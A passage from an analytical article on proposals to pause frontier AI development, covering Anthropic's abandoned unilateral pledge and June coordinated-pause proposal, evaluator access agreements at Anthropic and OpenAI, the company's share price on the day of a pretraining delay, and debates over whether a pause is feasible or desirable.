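Anthropic's policy on severe risks, for example, includes a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" in AI research. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not describe herself as one of the investigators, then wrote that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already, in a comment quoted by thezvi. Anthropic co-founder McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy, according to ETV Bharat. Outsiders would struggle to settle a disagreement between these assessments because much of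 METR's evidence is redacted.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, objected to this kind of discretion after the summer pauses. He told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and that companies should use the extra time to add serious preventive controls. A fixed end date would be more predictable, but the pause could end before companies had added those controls.

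### Anthropic's abandoned pledge and its June proposal

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safety measures, even if no other company did the same. TIME reported in 2024 that Amodei hoped this would push competitors to make similar commitments and eventually lead to binding rules. The 2025 version of the policy also provided for pausing training, but in February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally.

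Competitors published their own policies, so the pledge had some of the influence Amodei wanted. But it was a weak commitment to stop, because Anthropic had written the terms and could rewrite them. It could publicly drop the obligation without violating the pledge, and the only likely penalty was damage to its reputation. Announcing the change was more honest than quietly ignoring the pledge, but a rival that had relied on the pledge and slowed down would have had no remedy.

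Four months later, on 4 June, Anthropic proposed a joint arrangement instead. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) describes it as asking the top laboratories to consider a globally coordinated agreement to pause or at least slow down. Anthropic argued that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less, because competitors would overtake it. Leading developers in several countries would have to act under the same conditions and be able to verify one another's compliance. Fudan University takes this to mean that both the US and China would have to join.

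Making each company's restraint depend on evidence that the others had stopped addresses the main weakness of the old pledge. Anthropic left most of the terms open. It offered treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model but was "short on specifics", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Inspectors can count missile silos but may have no way to detect a new algorithm, and the company acknowledged that AI would be harder to verify than nuclear weapons.

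Many critics doubted Anthropic's motives. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think the company was genuinely calling for a slowdown. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing three days earlier, and on 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fudan University treats the release as evidence that leading firms won't voluntarily slow down. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the competition while it was ahead.

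The release was consistent with Anthropic's offer, because the company had offered to stop only as part of a group. That condition also makes the offer weak evidence that Anthropic would stop. Anthropic gave up almost nothing by making the offer while agreement was unlikely, and a company with no intention of stopping could have said the same thing. A more convincing offer would name the competitors that had to join, the work Anthropic would halt and the inspectors it would admit. It would also bind the company to stop once those conditions were met, so that rivals could test the offer by accepting it.

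### Promised and actual access for evaluators

In September, Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. He committed Anthropic to giving outside teams "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could report incidents and check whether the company was following its own safety practices. He compared the teams to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Altman called the arrangement a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, Huamani and Chan reported.

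Anthropic first named Accenture as an evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic would pay for the work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator that reports a secret training run could lose a valuable client, so it would be more tempted to stay silent.

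Evaluators also need the freedom to publish. As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could say, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions and said its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but was not seeking approval over whole reports.

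Anthropic's later agreement with METR was considerably better. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't block their reports and can request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, for instance, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

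OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, but thezvi concludes that the access falls well short of Altman's promise. The engagements are short pilots without access to the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom the assessors can talk to. None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the agreements as a retreat. OpenAI presented the agreements as a first phase, so later ones could be broader.

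The publication rules would limit what assessors could tell the public during a pause. Transluce, one of the four assessors, can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so it couldn't tell the public about a forbidden model that OpenAI used only in-house. Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which would at least warn other participants.

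In the compliance condition, the chance of detection must include the chance that evaluators can report a violation to someone with the power to respond. If they would notice 80 per cent of forbidden training runs but could report only half of those, the effective chance is 40 per cent, and the penalty needed to deter a $10 billion gain doubles from $12.5 billion to $25 billion. A coordinated pause could avoid much of this increase by letting evaluators report violations confidentially to a regulator or a joint body, without publishing trade secrets.

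In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of the METR team that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," because they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He is probably right about a full safety assessment, but checking for a large training run is a narrower task, and six people with complete job records might be able to do it. Checking thousands of employees for forbidden research would take many more people.

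### Anthropic's share price on the day of the delay

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent, to $106.45, on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the pretraining delay, according to WPXI. There are several more ordinary explanations for the rise than investors rewarding the company for slowing down.

Anthropic's shares had fallen 26.5 per cent in the four days after its listing. On Monday they were rising for a second straight session during a wider rebound in AI stocks, according to finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut* reports that the investment bank Baird began covering Anthropic that day with a favourable rating and a $125 price target. MarketBeat mentions expected purchases by index funds and lists the delay as a negative. A German stock report, *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), relays Motley Fool's view that the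 essay was not driving the price, though the delay may have eased investors' worries about regulation. The shares kept rising and hit a record on 3 December during a six-session rally, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

The price change therefore can't show whether investors liked the delay. At most, it suggests that their worry about a six-week delay did not outweigh the day's good news, which is plausible because Anthropic kept selling its existing models. The price change is poor evidence of how investors would react to a pause that stopped research or lasted for years. If the delay cost Anthropic little, it also gives competitors little reason to believe that the company would accept a costly pause.

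### Is a full pause infeasible or undesirable?

In his November essay, Amodei argued that a pause is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he thinks developers can build it safely.

The worry about authoritarian states applies most strongly to a pause that only American companies observe. thezvi thinks the US lead is large enough to manage the danger, especially since China might not push far beyond the American frontier on its own. The AI Futures Project puts the lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the US halted, because much of China's progress depends on copying American models and methods. The US could resume if China got close. A six-month pause might end before China caught up, but a pause of several years would need China's participation.

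That estimate is uncertain, and a country that waits until its rival has almost caught up would have to restart in a hurry, when caution mattered most. But racing has a similar weakness, because the AI Futures Project notes that American companies can't yet protect their models from a foreign government's hackers, so China could obtain a dangerous model soon after a US company built it. Pausing while improving security might even give the US a larger lead later.

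A joint pause would avoid the problem if both countries could verify it. Fudan University doubts that they could, because companies can train in private data centres and thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups also work on AI. It adds that several generations of models could appear while diplomats negotiate. How serious these objections are depends on the pause's scope. Most start-ups lack the tens of thousands of chips needed for a frontier run, so a pause on large training runs could ignore them. A pause on research would have to cover them, because a small group might discover a better method. Slow negotiations are a good reason to prepare the inspections before agreeing on when to use them.

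Amodei supports some international limits. Huamani and Chan reported that he argued in September that slowing AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, and that he compared this to treaties that capped missile numbers while preserving each side's deterrent. Inspectors who could verify a speed limit might also be able to verify a halt, so his argument is better read as saying that states would be less likely to agree to a halt because they would have to give up more.

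Amodei's point about benefits applies even to a pause that everyone joins. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Even a short delay could be fatal for someone in his father's position.

Supporters of a pause can answer with a rough calculation. Suppose AI would bring equal benefits in each of the next 100 years, and a catastrophe at the start would eliminate all of those benefits. A one-year delay loses one year of benefits, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. Someone who cares mainly about people who are already ill would give the first few years more weight and need a larger reduction in risk to justify the delay. Amodei himself wrote that an extra year or two of alignment work could "greatly reduce the risk", which suggests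 he would accept a substantial delay if it came from slower progress.

Amodei's third reason, and the hardest to assess, is that the risk depends on how carefully developers build AI and can be very small if they choose well. thezvi agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but says Amodei doesn't explain why this would hold for much stronger ones, or why Anthropic would notice in time if it didn't. A pause would remove less risk if Amodei is right, but if he is wrong, his promise to stop is another ending condition that only Anthropic can judge.

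thezvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. Only the argument about authoritarian states depends on who takes part, so a "no" would mean that he thinks AI's benefits and the prospect of building it safely are enough to reject a pause that everyone observed. A "yes" would leave him disagreeing with its supporters mainly about verification and politics. It would also fit Anthropic's June proposal more easily, although a company can want a working brake without wanting to use it yet.

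Supporters disagree about when to start aggressive limits. Everyone at the AI Futures Project wants them in place by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Some think starting them now would clearly do good, while others expect it to be neutral or only slightly beneficial. All of them favour trying moderate limits immediately, partly because governments and companies would need practice before they could run a stricter pause well.
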